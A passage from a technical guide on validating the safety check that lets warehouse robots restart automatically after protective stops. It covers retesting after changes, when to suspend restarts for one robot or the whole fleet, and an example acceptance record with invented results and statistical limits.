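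| A new version of any predictor, or a higher threshold | The whole panel, on unsafe cases that no developer has seen |
| A new or moved sensor, or new image processing | The whole panel, on new recordings |
| A new site, shift pattern, type of load or work clothing | The whole panel, on cases from the new conditions |
| New comparison or timing code | The deliberate faults and a replay of the recorded cases |

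Replaying the old cases after an update takes little effort and shows which ones the new version misjudges that the previous version got right, but it doesn't replace a test on new cases.

Evidence from an old site may retain some value at a new one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, assume 90% confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old. In their numerical example, 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions replace about 120 from the new, and the benefit levels off as more old evidence is added. They base the 90% on a drop in the share of adverse scenes from 14% to 9%. That would be weak grounds for a warehouse, since a quieter site may still contain a danger the old one never had. The method also assumes that the system itself hasn't changed, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

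### Reasons to suspend automatic restarts

A fault confined to one robot justifies stopping automatic restarts on that robot. If other robots could share the cause, the suspension should cover the fleet. For the warehouse, the rules could be:

- **One robot:** a predictor fails the dummy test, a sensor gives invalid data, or the installed software differs from the approved version.
- **Whole fleet:** staff confirm a joint false clearance, two robots fail the dummy test in the same way, or a predictor's weekly blocks fall far outside the normal range without an explanation.
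- **Affected area:** the lighting, loads or clothing there no longer match the approved conditions.

People then inspect and release the robots as they did before. Automatic restarts resume only after somebody has found the cause and the corrected check has passed a joint retest. A week without false clearances is not enough, because they are so rare that a faulty check would usually go a week without one.

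### An acceptance record for the warehouse robot

Suppose the fleet of fifty has run in shadow mode for twelve weeks and made about 2,000 unsafe requests. The record could look like this, with invented results.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Scope | Restarts after protective stops, up to four metres forward at walking pace, in lit aisles; a person handles emergency stops and suspected contact |
| Configuration | Exact versions of the three predictors, thresholds, sensors and comparison code |
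| Budget | 5 false clearances in 100,000 unsafe requests |
| Scanner | Missed 12 of 2,000 unsafe requests; upper limit 1.05% |
| Predictors together | No joint clearance in 800 different staged scenes that the scanner misses; upper limit 0.46% |
| Scanner and predictors combined | Upper limit 4.8 in 100,000 |
| Simulation | One joint clearance in 60,000 scenes: a person kneeling behind a hanging load; the crew repeated it with a dummy and two predictors blocked |
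| Deliberate faults | The check held the robot in all 59 camera freezes; each predictor could hold the robot alone |
| False holds | 5.6% of safe requests |
| Decision | Automatic restarts on ten robots for six months; the other forty stay in shadow mode |

Each of the two measured limits has 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. The simulated scenes don't count towards the limits, but they revealed a situation worth staging.

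The weakest entry is the set of 800 staged scenes. The crew had to model them on just the 12 real requests that the scanner had missed, and a sample that small could easily lack a kind of danger that makes up a fifth of such requests. If all three predictors clear that kind, the check exceeds its budget about twentyfold. This is why the decision covers only ten robots. Over the next six months, the fleet should provide about 26 more real requests that the scanner misses, and the crew can then check whether the staged scenes resemble them.
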